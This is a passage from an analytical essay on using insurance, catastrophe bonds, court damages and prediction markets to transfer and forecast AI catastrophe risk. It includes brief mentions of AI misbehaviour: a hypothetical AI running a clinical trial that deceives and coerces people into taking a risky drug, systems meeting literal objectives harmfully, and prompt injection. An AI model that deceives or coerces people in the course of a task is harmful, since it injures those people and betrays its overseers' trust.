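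Investors also charge a premium for unfamiliar risks, and that premium can shrink while the risk grows. In 2024, the insurer Beazley sold three cyber catastrophe bonds with an average modelled expected loss of 1.15% and an average spread of 12.25%. Its next series, in late 2025, had a higher expected loss of 1.39% but a spread of only 8.83%, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*. Anyone who assumed that the spread was a fixed multiple of the risk would have concluded that the risk had fallen by 28%, when the modelled expected loss had risen by 21%. An AI bond that nobody wanted one year might therefore sell two years later even if AI had become no safer.

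Sometimes a bond is missing from the market because nobody offered it. By early September 2026, sponsors had issued no cyber catastrophe bonds of the widely marketed "144A" type that year. Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) reports that Brittany Baker of CyberCube, a cyber risk modelling firm, attributed this to conditions in the wider insurance market and said investors were still keen. Artemis also reported that the rating agency AM Best expected plentiful insurance and reinsurance, along with muted demand for cover, to keep growth modest. This doesn't refute the narrower claim about bonds that investors have turned down. But if a developer sounds out investors privately and gives up, outsiders may struggle to tell whether investors turned the bond down or nobody offered it.

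An unsold bond is weak evidence of higher risk. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is much higher than developers admit. If the bonds would go unsold 80% of the time in that case and 60% of the time otherwise, the regulator should raise its estimate to only 25% when they don't sell.

Comparing developers would reveal more. If two of them offered bonds with the same trigger, length and coupon, and only one sold, the difference would be hard to explain by the bonds' novelty or by investors' fear of a fall in technology shares.

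### AI risk bonds

A separate 2026 proposal, for AI risk bonds, targets AI systems already in use. The developer would choose the event that triggers a payout, on the reasoning that no regulator could list every way an AI system might misbehave. For example, the bond might pay if a chatbot kept giving confident falsehoods where accuracy mattered, or if a system achieved its literal objective in a harmful way. Investors' money would be held in escrow to compensate victims.

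A small economic model supports the proposal. Let Z be the impact of the AI system, with harm counted as negative. Investors think Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with centre μ and spread s. They lose everything if Z falls to a threshold τ or below, and the probability of that is

p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

A representative investor puts all their money either into a safe asset, which turns each dollar into r dollars, or into the bond, which turns it into R dollars or nothing. The investor gets utility 1 − e^(−aw) from ending up with w dollars, where a larger a means more dislike of risk. Competition among investors pushes R to the level at which both choices are equally attractive:

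(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

Solving for the bond's extra return gives

R − r = (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p·e^(ar))].

If μ is 1, τ is −3 and s is 1, then p is 1.8%. If the safe asset pays 4% and a is 2, the bond has to pay an extra 6.9 percentage points. If the developer then discloses more about how its system works, and investors become surer of what it will do, s falls. At an s of 0.8, p is 0.7% and the extra return is 2.4 points, which saves the developer about $4.4 million a year on a $100 million bond. Making the system safer, which raises μ, also lowers the yield.

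This is the argument that yields would discipline developers, and it doesn't require the yield to be an accurate probability. A bad safety audit may cost a developer nothing today, but it would hurt if it raised the developer's borrowing costs. In the model, however, disclosure only makes investors surer of the same average impact. If disclosure also revealed bad news and lowered μ from 1 to 0, p would rise to 2.3%, and a developer who expected that would have a reason not to disclose.

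The model also shows how little the yield reveals about p to someone who doesn't know how much investors dislike risk.

| Dislike of risk (a) | Extra return needed for a 1.8% chance of total loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 percentage points |
| 2 | 6.9 percentage points |
| 3 | 16.8 percentage points |
| 4 | No return is high enough |

The last row shows another way a bond can go unsold when no one disputes the odds. The result is extreme because the investor in the model stakes everything on a single bond. A fund that bought a small share of the bond would behave more like an investor with a low value of a.

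In this model, the yield depends on investors' beliefs about μ and s. The proposal calls the market price a discovery mechanism, yet investors aren't expected to understand AI and would rely on ratings from accredited auditors. The auditors would have to judge μ and s, but their role is also limited to certifying that a developer manages its risks well, without predicting what will happen. Information would therefore pass from the auditors' inspection to a rating, then to investors' beliefs, and then to the yield. If the auditors missed a serious flaw, the yield would be low as well, and a regulator who took the low yield as confirmation of the good rating would be counting the same mistake twice.

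Some investors might do their own research, which would add new information to the yield, but they would need a good reason to pay for it. Suppose a fund held $5 million of a bond and discovered that the annual probability of a total loss was one percentage point higher than the rating implied. Selling would avoid an expected loss of $50,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for even one engineer capable of evaluating a frontier model. A much larger market might support such research, and according to the proposal, investors will demand better ratings as more money comes to depend on them. The improvement would then come through the ratings, so the proposal's safeguards for auditors are especially important. A neutral body could assign auditors in rotation, ban them from consulting for the developers they rate, and have peers review a sample of their reports.

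Investors would dislike a vague trigger, but the proposal's own model contradicts its claim that they would also demand a higher yield for one that is too narrow. In the model, they would accept a lower yield, because a bond that almost never pays victims is a very safe investment. Moving τ from −3 to −5 in the example above cuts the extra return from 6.9 points to 0.9, although the AI system is equally dangerous. A developer could therefore lower the yield it has to pay by promising victims less, and someone other than the investors would have to prevent that.

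Timing is also a problem. If the yield is fixed when the bond is sold, a developer that cuts its safety budget the following month pays nothing extra until it issues another bond. Tying the coupon to an index avoids this, but then the auditors decide how much the coupon changes.

### A state guarantee with a surveyed price

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) separates risk transfer from risk forecasting. The government would cover the damage from AI disasters that private insurers can't, and a survey of experts would determine what developers pay for that coverage. If the experts were wrong, developers would pay too much or too little, but victims would still have a claim on the state.

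Every developer training a model above a certain size would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. Surveyed experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power was to cause each one. If they put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.01%, for instance, the fee might be $100 million. The survey would be repeated regularly, perhaps yearly, with the fee scale fixed in between. Respondents would earn money through the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

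The fee is openly based on the experts' forecast, which is a strength. It includes no loading for investors, so nobody has to estimate how much to subtract, and it couldn't be mistaken for independent confirmation of the experts' opinion. It can also cover extinction, which an insurance price can't, because the experts surveyed are paid before any disaster. Trout accepts that a government couldn't pay out after extinction either. For that part of the risk, the fee is only a tax meant to make developers more careful.

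Developers would have a reason to understate the danger. Suppose the fee is based on the average of 100 answers and would otherwise be $100 million. A developer that answers zero saves about $1 million on each training run, so a reward of a few thousand dollars for honesty wouldn't offset the savings. Trout suggests either making the rewards much larger or ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee.

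Ignoring a developer's answer when setting its own fee removes its reason to understate the risk, but gives it a reason to exaggerate, since a high estimate still raises competitors' fees. Trout sees this as a way to break up collusion, because each developer gains by breaking an agreement to give low estimates. The exaggeration would still distort the overall estimate unless independent experts greatly outnumbered the developers, as Trout recommends. The scheme would also include fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers. Participants would be barred from polling the experts just before the official survey, because the truth serum depends on people using their own knowledge to guess what others think.

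A harder problem is deciding what the fee should depend on. Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees, which rose with a reactor's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to be careful about anything else. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault. For the fee to reward safety, the survey would have to cover particular developers' safeguards, which most outside experts know little about.

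Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a matching rule called quadratic financing. The rule adds up the square roots of the private contributions to a project and squares the result to set the project's total funding. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The rule therefore favours research that many developers find useful. But one developer posing as four could collect the $12 million, so the programme would need to verify contributors' identities.

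The same author's later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favors a mutual owned by the developers. It points out that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the AI industry, and that a government agency, like insurers, would struggle to price the risk.

### Making courts price the near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would have courts charge for catastrophic risk after a smaller accident, because no court can collect damages for a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system. A court could add punitive damages when an AI system caused a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* describes this as pulling the liability forward.

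In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, which is divided among the hundred people harmed, so each receives a further $20 million.

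The formula for each person's share is in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's harm, and CT is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure over all compensable harms. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, CP / CT is 1/100 and EP / EA is 1, which gives $20 million.

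N contains the forecast. Weil would have evaluators estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that the system was capable of taking it and the chance that, if capable, it would. Multiplying chances of 1% and 20%, for instance, would give the 0.2% in the example. The award would then be the evaluators' estimate multiplied by the size of the disaster. A trial might improve that estimate, because each side would hire experts and try to discredit the other's.

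Weil also argues that juries would know more than regulators do, since they would decide after a particular system had failed in a particular way. This advantage is limited, because Weil says the accident may help evaluators choose which routes to examine but shouldn't change the probabilities they give. N has to reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it deployed the system. Jurors who had just heard from 100 injured people might find it hard to follow that rule.

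The formula needs a second forecast. Weil wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, but suggests that finding CT mostly requires counting the harm the system actually did. Suppose the clinical trial had a 10% chance of going wrong. A developer that would owe $2 billion only if it did would expect to pay $200 million. To raise that expected payment to $2 billion, the court has to set CT to the harm expected in advance, which is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. CP / CT then becomes 1/10, so each participant receives $200 million and the total is $20 billion. The award has to be larger when the near miss is less likely, and at some point the developer can't pay that either.

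Trout makes four objections to this plan:

- It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process.
- Smaller harms that go along with uninsurable risks may be hard to find.
- Courts' estimates would be improvised and would vary a lot from case to case.
- The signal to developers would be so indirect and noisy that they might prefer to spend their money on lawyers.

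Weil concedes some of the legal difficulty. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards many times larger than the ordinary damages, and here the ratio is 200 to 1. But state courts could change the rule, or a legislature could change it before any accident so that developers know what to expect. Weil answers doubts about the quality of the estimates by saying that any policy for reducing AI risk assumes some estimate of that risk, even if nobody writes it down. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation, but it is less persuasive against Trout's scheme, which combines many people's estimates and publishes the price before a developer starts training.

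The most serious weakness is that a catastrophe may come without a smaller accident first. Weil accepts that the plan works badly if such warnings are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to think they are. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also agreed that liability might encourage developers to eliminate these warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He proposed giving EP / EA a lot of weight, so that plaintiffs would receive little extra for injuries that had little to do with catastrophe. Even so, a developer that prevented every smaller accident and left the catastrophic risk untouched would pay no punitive damages.

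The plan also transfers none of the catastrophic risk, because the $2 billion goes to the participants in the clinical trial and the victims of a later catastrophe would receive none of it. Weil suggests adding compulsory liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Developers would start paying as soon as they deployed a system, but the insurer would have to predict how a jury would judge the experts' predictions, and would add its own loading to the premium.

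### Paying people before the disaster

"Apocalypse insurance", proposed on an online forum, would make AI developers immediately pay cash to everyone they endanger, like a fee for permission to risk people's lives. Because people receive the money while they can still spend it, the price doesn't fall to zero when the risk is extinction. The proposal is offered as a matter of principle, with no expectation that governments will adopt it.

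The price would depend almost entirely on whose forecast the government used. If the world is worth 20 years of its economic output, or about $2,000 trillion, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 implies an expected loss of $7.6 trillion. Spread over 77 years, that is roughly $100 billion a year, compared with about $780 billion a year using the AI experts' 3%. Developers might instead offer a share of the wealth they hope to create, which the government would also have to forecast. People would still bear the whole loss if the disaster came, so the payments would compensate them for the risk without transferring any of it.

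## Where the two aims conflict

Better drafting would fix some of the problems with instruments meant to both transfer and forecast risk, but not all of them, because the conditions that make a risk easy to insure often make it harder to forecast.

### Information that arrives too early

An accurate forecast can make a loss uninsurable if people learn it before they buy cover. Jack Hirshleifer showed this in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). People can share a loss only while they don't know who will suffer it, so public news revealing who will can leave all of them worse off on average.

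If everyone thinks two AI developers each have a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss this year, each can insure itself for $1 million, ignoring loading. An auditor then finds that one has no risk and the other has a 2% risk. The safe developer no longer needs cover, and the dangerous one has to pay $2 million. The average premium is still $1 million, but the audit has replaced a certain payment of $1 million with an even chance of paying nothing or $2 million. Nobody sold insurance against the audit's result.

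This gamble does little harm. For a developer with $40 million and the logarithmic utility described earlier, it is about as bad as losing $13,000 for certain. The harm grows as the forecast improves. Suppose one of 100 developers is going to cause a loss, and before anyone knows which, each can buy $100 million of cover for $1 million. If a perfect audit identified that developer, the other 99 wouldn't buy cover, and it could get $100 million of cover only by paying $100 million.

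Hirshleifer's result assumes that nobody can use the information to prevent the loss, but AI developers often can. If the dangerous developer could halve its risk with $600,000 of testing, the audit would save a net $400,000. Each developer had an even chance of being the dangerous one, so the audit would be worth about $200,000 to each, far more than the $13,000 cost of the gamble. Hirshleifer's effect is therefore a good argument for selling insurance before the audit, but a poor argument against auditing AI systems at all.

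If both developers sign a three-year policy at 1% and the audit comes two months later, they keep their cover whatever it finds. An ordinary catastrophe bond works similarly, because later news changes its resale price but not the protection the sponsor has already bought. However, the contract has to stop the safe developer from leaving, since that developer now pays $1 million a year for nothing. It also gives the dangerous developer no reason to fix what the audit found. An insurer could add a surcharge for faults that a developer leaves unrepaired for, say, 90 days, and ignore risks the developer can't do anything about, but it would be difficult to tell the two apart.

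### Who knows more than whom

Information that only the insurance buyer has causes more trouble. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained, mainly through the example of used cars, how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In insurance, the buyer usually knows more about the risk than the seller does.

Suppose five developers have yearly risks of 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 3%. Each knows its own risk and will pay up to 1.2 times its expected loss. The insurer knows only the average risk of its customers and charges each a premium that exactly covers that average.

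| Price, as a share of cover | Developers still willing to buy | Their average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 1.5%, 2% and 3% | 2.2% |
| 2.2% | 2% and 3% | 2.5% |
| 2.5% | 3% | 3% |

Only the most dangerous developer ends up insured. The price also becomes a bad forecast, because 3% is correct for that developer but nearly twice the industry average.

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), showed that insurers can sometimes get customers to reveal their risk by offering a choice of policies. Suppose a developer has $200 million, faces a possible loss of $100 million and has logarithmic utility. The insurer offers full cover for 3% of the amount covered, or limited cover for 1%. To stop developers with a 3% risk from choosing the cheaper policy, the insurer has to limit its cover to about $26 million. Developers with a 1% risk then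 choose that policy, so the insurer can forecast each developer's risk, but only by leaving $74 million of the safer developers' possible loss uninsured. Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that in some markets no such set of policies is stable, because a competitor can always attract the safest customers.

Compulsory insurance keeps the safer developers in the market, and an audit that both developer and insurer can see removes the developer's information advantage. But if the audit comes before the insurance is sold, Hirshleifer's problem returns, because developers can no longer insure against the risk of a bad audit result.

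Prediction markets depend on traders who know more than the other side, the same kind of people insurers worry about. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody could recover the cost of finding it out, so prices have to stay somewhat wrong for research to be profitable.

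Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) that traders who start from the same beliefs won't trade at all if their only reason to do so is new private information. If one of them offers to sell a contract on an AI disaster for 5 cents, the others will infer that it is probably worth less and won't buy it.

The economist Robin Hanson designed a way to pay for the missing trades. A sponsor funds an automated dealer that always offers both sides of the bet and adjusts its price after each trade. If the price is π, a trader who knows that the probability is p and moves the price there expects to earn

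b × [p ln(p/π) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − π))]

where b sets the size of the subsidy. With a price of 1 cent, a true probability of 2% and b at $100,000, the expected profit is about $390. To reward $50,000 of research, b would have to be about $12.8 million, and the sponsor could then lose up to $59 million if the disaster happened. That money would go to the people who had bet on the disaster, whether or not it had harmed them.

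Insurance buyers could supply the subsidy instead, because they have a reason to trade that Milgrom and Stokey's result leaves out. A hospital may knowingly pay $3 million for cover with an expected payout of $2 million, and the extra $1 million could attract sellers who do their own research. This is the best argument for combining the two jobs in one market. But well-informed sellers will take the business only when they find the risk is lower than the price implies. At a fixed price, the hospital would find plenty of cover in its safe years and little in its dangerous ones.

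### Profiting from someone else's disaster

Insurance law prevents most potential forecasters from buying policies, because a buyer needs an insurable interest, meaning that the loss would hurt them. Britain's Parliament imposed this rule on marine insurance in 1745, complaining that people had insured ships they owned no part of and that fraudsters had destroyed many of the ships. It extended the rule to life insurance in 1774, and American states have similar rules. Property insurers also normally pay no more than the buyer has lost, so a disaster can't make the buyer richer.

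Forecasting needs the opposite rule, one that lets people bet on losses they have no stake in. An independent researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw in an AI model may have no money at stake in the hospitals that use it, so she can't insure them, even though her opinion of the risk may be the best available. She can buy a catastrophe bond if she thinks the risk is lower than the price implies, but to bet that it is higher, she has to find someone who will lend her a bond to sell.

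Prediction markets let outsiders take either side, which creates the opposite danger. In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was about to open the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would have bet on political, economic and military developments in eight Middle Eastern countries. Its website showed sample contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and on a North Korean missile attack. Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced it as a betting parlour for terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Hanson, who helped design the market, has argued that most of its questions would have been about subjects such as economic growth and political stability, and that the stakes would have been small.

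Stakes large enough to attract good forecasters would also attract saboteurs. If a contract that pays $1 after a disaster costs 1 cent, $100,000 buys contracts that would pay $10 million, provided that other traders put up the remaining $9.9 million. An exchange could cap each trader's payout at $10,000, which is too little to tempt many people into attacking a power grid. But a trader who correctly put the chance of disaster at 2% would then expect to gain only $100, which is too little to pay for serious research.

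American law addresses this danger through the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets. The statute lets the agency block contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*). The agency's existing rules ban all five kinds outright (the law firm Cahill, *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets*, 2026).

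The CFTC has approved a rule that will replace the ban with a review of each contract, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, published on 4 December 2026. If the agency issues no order within 90 days, trading can continue. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication. It will probably make little difference to contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war, since the CFTC expects to reject the "overwhelming majority" of them.

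A contract on an accidental AI outage seems to fall outside all five categories. A contract on an AI-assisted nerve agent attack would count as terrorism and almost certainly be rejected. Cyberattacks are harder to classify. The CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), describes contracts on federal crimes as very likely to be unacceptable, but makes an exception for general crime rates over long periods. A contract on a year's total losses from AI-assisted fraud might therefore be allowed, while one on the hacking of a particular company would not. Prediction markets will have more freedom to forecast AI accidents than deliberate misuse, which includes some of the disasters that governments fear most.

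The proposal also shows how far a prediction market regulator can favour forecasting over risk transfer. The CFTC wrote that a contract's direct use for hedging was "of limited importance" and asked instead whether its price could guide other decisions. EconoTimes lists both hedging and price discovery among the final rule's factors, so the agency may now give hedging somewhat more weight.

The CFTC argues against contracts on violence largely on the grounds that their prices would be poor forecasts. People who know about a planned military attack are not allowed to trade on what they know, so the price comes from people who are mostly guessing. A terrorist could also bet against an attack to make it look unlikely. In April 2026, the agency charged an American service member with using confidential information about a military operation to trade contracts related to Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro.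 If the charge is true, the trades probably made the price more accurate, but they could also have revealed the operation.

AI laboratories have a milder version of this problem. An engineer who knows that a new model failed a safety test usually must keep the result confidential, and so can't lawfully trade on it. Outside researchers can still test public models, so prices for AI accidents can be based on more than guesses. But the people who know most about an unreleased model would be missing from the market. It would be safer to have them report what they know to a regulator, who can act on it without paying anyone when the disaster happens.

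### What counts as the disaster

Victims want a contract that pays for every kind of AI harm, including kinds nobody foresaw when the parties signed it, while forecasters want one tied to a narrow, unambiguous event. The CFTC likewise treats vague settlement terms as a reason to reject a contract, and looks for criteria that are clear, objective and publicly verifiable.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster in the next year. A narrow payout trigger covers most of the ways it might happen. A broad one covers nearly all of them but also causes payouts for many ordinary computer failures.

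| | Narrow trigger | Broad trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of paying for an AI disaster | 0.6% | 0.95% |
| Chance of paying for something else | 0.2% | 2% |
| Total chance of a payout | 0.8% | 2.95% |
| AI disasters that leave victims unpaid | 40% | 5% |
| Payouts that AI caused | 75% | 32% |

Victims are much better off with the broad trigger. A regulator who wants to know the chance of an AI disaster is better off with the narrow trigger, because its figure of 0.8% is much closer to the actual 1% than the broad trigger's 2.95%.

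Even if payouts were based on industry-wide losses, someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused, as a reader replying to AI Frontiers pointed out. The reader asked about a case in which AI helps someone obtain a biological weapon and that person uses it. Lawyers could argue for years about whether AI caused the resulting losses. Another reader objected that after the worst catastrophes there would be "no courts, no measurement, no industry".

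The two aims also favor different contract lengths. If a faulty diagnostic model misses cancers in 2027, some patients might not discover the harm until 2032. Their cover has to stay open at least until then, but forecasters want results within months. A contract that closed at the end of 2027 would miss the harm these patients discovered later.

The simplest remedy is to write two contracts. Victims get cover with broad terms and a long period for making claims, while a separate market or panel forecasts a few narrow events, such as a cloud outage of more than 12 hours that an official investigation attributes to AI. Someone still has to estimate how those events relate to total harm, but can do so openly. With a single contract, either the victims or the forecasters have to accept a trigger that doesn't suit their purpose. The World Bank's pandemic bonds drew heavy criticism for conditions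 that delayed their payout during COVID-19.

### Subsidies and trade secrets

Government support makes insurance easier to buy, but it also makes the price harder to interpret as a measure of risk. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the federal terrorism backstop followed attacks that had cost insurers $32.5 billion and made cover so scarce that large construction projects stalled. Builders needed that cover whether or not its price reflected the risk of another attack.

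Suppose a group of hospitals has expected AI losses of $1 million a year and the government pays 60% of them for free. The insurer then needs to charge for only $400,000 of expected loss. If the government raises its share to 80%, that amount falls to $200,000. An analyst who ignored the subsidy might conclude that AI had become half as dangerous.

A government could keep the subsidy and still get a usable price by requiring insurers to sell a small part of the cover, perhaps 5%, without government support. The price of that part would still include loading. The government could also price the backstop with a separate forecast. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that prediction markets might one day help with this, but says they are far from ready.

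Prices can also be too low without government help. According to the same article, insurers entering a new market may deliberately undercharge to win customers and collect claims data that competitors don't have. A cheap AI policy might therefore mean that the insurer thinks the risk is small, or that it is undercharging to learn how large the risk is.

Insurers want to keep their risk data and forecasts private, although forecasts are most valuable to society when everyone can see them. If an insurer spends $5 million on a model of AI failures and publishes the results, its competitors can use them to set their own prices without paying for the research.

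Fear of lawsuits causes further secrecy. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that after a cyberattack, the lawyers insurers provide sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards the victim had, because a plaintiff could use the record in court. The insurer's claims files then lack the information it needs to work out which safeguards prevent attacks. In some cases, according to Trout, lawyers have even stopped forensic investigators from sharing their findings with the victim.

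Requiring companies to report incidents to a neutral body would help both insurers and forecasters. CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to host a national database modelled on the confidential system through which pilots and other aviation workers report safety problems. Insurers could keep their pricing models secret while sharing the raw facts. Confidential reports wouldn't help the public much by themselves, so the institute would also have to publish totals.

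### Deterrence depends on price differences

As with the flat premiums discussed earlier, a developer's incentive to take care comes from the discount for doing so, even if the premium is a poor forecast of risk. Suppose one developer has a 1% annual chance of causing a $100 million loss and another has a 3% chance. The second could lower its risk to 1% by spending $1.5 million a year, which would reduce its expected annual loss by $2 million.

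| Way of setting premiums | Safer developer pays | More dangerous developer pays | Reward for becoming safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same price for both | $2 million | $2 million | Nothing |
| Expected loss plus $5 million | $6 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| Five times expected loss | $5 million | $15 million | $10 million |

The flat price is the best forecast of the industry's losses because it is exactly right on average, but it gives the dangerous developer no reason to improve. The second method overstates both risks by $5 million but still provides the correct reward for reducing risk. The third makes it worth spending up to $10 million to prevent $2 million of expected harm. That is too much for society, although harm above the policy limit might justify some of the excess.

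The level of the premium matters for a different decision, how much AI to develop and deploy. Economists distinguish a company's level of care from its level of activity. A driver's care is how safely she drives each mile, and her activity is how many miles she drives. A flat premium per mile gives her no reason to drive more safely, but it may lead her to drive less. The main dispute over whether insurers can regulate AI developers concerns this difference.

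### What cyber insurers managed to price

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that insurers will reward safer AI developers, because insurers largely failed to reward companies for making their computer networks safer. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, hoping that lower premiums would spread good security practices as they had spread smoke detectors and sprinklers. The market grew, but most insurers still set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security would pay about the same as before.

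Part of the problem was that insurers could not easily check customers' security. They relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication (a second check at login) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Better inspections cost money and annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding insurer. Attackers also kept changing their methods. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, which suggests they had misjudged the overall level of risk as well as the differences between customers.

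Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. If a criminal uses AI to find a software flaw and write malware, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work, so an insurer wouldn't know what to reward. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and common enough to produce good data. For most other AI risks, they would rather have regulators require incident reports, audits and tests, though they admit that regulators will face many of the same difficulties.

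An IBM survey they cite suggests a more hopeful possibility. In the survey, 13% of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies had no access controls for their AI systems. An insurer could demand access controls without a sophisticated risk model. But the survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 97% figure doesn't show how many of the companies without a breach also lacked access controls.

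Cristian Trout replied in December 2025 with *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which accepts that insurers may struggle to measure a particular developer's safety but argues that crude prices can still limit the amount of risky activity. If premiums are based on the size of a company's operations and the industries it serves, they rise as it deploys more AI, so the company pays some of the cost of future harm before the harm happens. Trout thinks that competition is pushing developers to deploy AI too fast and that higher premiums would slow them down.

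This is a good argument, but only for part of the problem. Suppose a developer earns $100,000 a year from each hospital that uses its system, and the expected harm is $120,000 per hospital. If the insurer charges $120,000 per hospital, the developer withdraws, which is better than letting it continue. Now suppose that $20,000 of testing per hospital would halve the expected harm to $60,000. The system would then be worth keeping, because the $100,000 in revenue exceeds the $80,000 total for testing and expected harm. But with a crude premium, the developer would still owe $120,000 per hospital after testing, so it withdraws a system that could have been made safe enough to keep.

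Crude prices also have to be about right on average, which brings back the forecasting problem that Trout's argument seems to avoid. Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable overall even though insurers can't price each customer accurately. But cyber insurers receive enough claims to notice when their premiums are too low and raise them. Insurers have no such claims for an AI catastrophe that has never happened. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts differed sixfold on the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity. An insurer that charged the hospital system's developer a sixth of the correct premium would ask for only $20,000 per hospital, and the developer would carry on. So Trout's reply works best for common harms such as data leaks and faulty advice, and less well for the catastrophes that most concern him.

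Besides setting premiums, insurers can refuse to cover a developer until it adopts particular safeguards, such as protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of an AI system. Trout adds that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and that an AI insurer could test a live model fairly cheaply by trying to make it misbehave. CSIS thinks cyber insurance matured without ever developing the means to check and control risk. Both could be right, since continuous scanning is recent. Testing a public chatbot is also much easier than checking how well a developer guards an unreleased model.

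Trout and his critics agree that the market won't solve this by default. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers typically respond to a new but limited risk by selling small policies and using the resulting claims to set prices. If a new risk is catastrophic, they leave the market because waiting for claims could ruin them. Trout's proposed mandate is meant to force a specialised insurer to study the risk in advance. Even prominent sceptics of regulation by insurance accept that specialists have a better record of reducing losses than general insurers.

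None of these tools will do much if developers don't have to pay for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this objection to a draft report for California's government, which had suggested that insurance could make companies bear these costs even without liability. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's 2025 law on frontier AI limits penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. If a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing an incident that does over $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is at least $10 million a year, but the expected penalty is at most $10,000. Private lawsuits might increase what the developer owes, but an insurer has no reason to offer a discount for preventing harm that neither it nor its customer will pay for.

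The liability rule also affects what insurers try to prevent. Under a negligence rule, an insurer can save money by helping a developer show that it followed normal industry practice, even if that practice is poor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that a single insurer covering the whole industry might avoid funding safety research, because better methods could raise the standard courts expect all its customers to meet. Trout prefers strict liability because the insurer can reduce its payouts only by making accidents rarer or less damaging, or by disputing who caused them.

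## Evidence from natural catastrophe bonds

Prices are most likely to reveal the probability of rare losses in the market for bonds that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. That market has grown to about $60 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* (2026). It has more than two decades of loss records, and scientists understand storms much better than anyone understands AI failures. But investors start with someone else's detailed estimate of the risk, so their prices help a forecaster only if they add information to that estimate.

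### Modellers estimate the loss and investors add the loading

An insurer that wants to sponsor a bond normally hires a modelling firm first. Tomunen describes the four parts of a typical model. The first is a large set of simulated disasters, each with a probability, such as hurricanes with different paths and strengths. The second lists the insured buildings and their locations, materials and replacement costs. The third estimates how much damage each disaster would do to each building, and the fourth applies deductibles and other policy terms to turn damage into insurance losses.

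Simulating thousands of years then produces three numbers for the bond: the yearly chance that investors lose their first dollar, the expected loss, and the yearly chance that they lose everything. Across the 675 bonds in Tomunen's sample, these averaged 3.2%, 2.3% and 1.8%. The average spread was 7.3%, so investors were paid about five percentage points more than the modelled expected loss.

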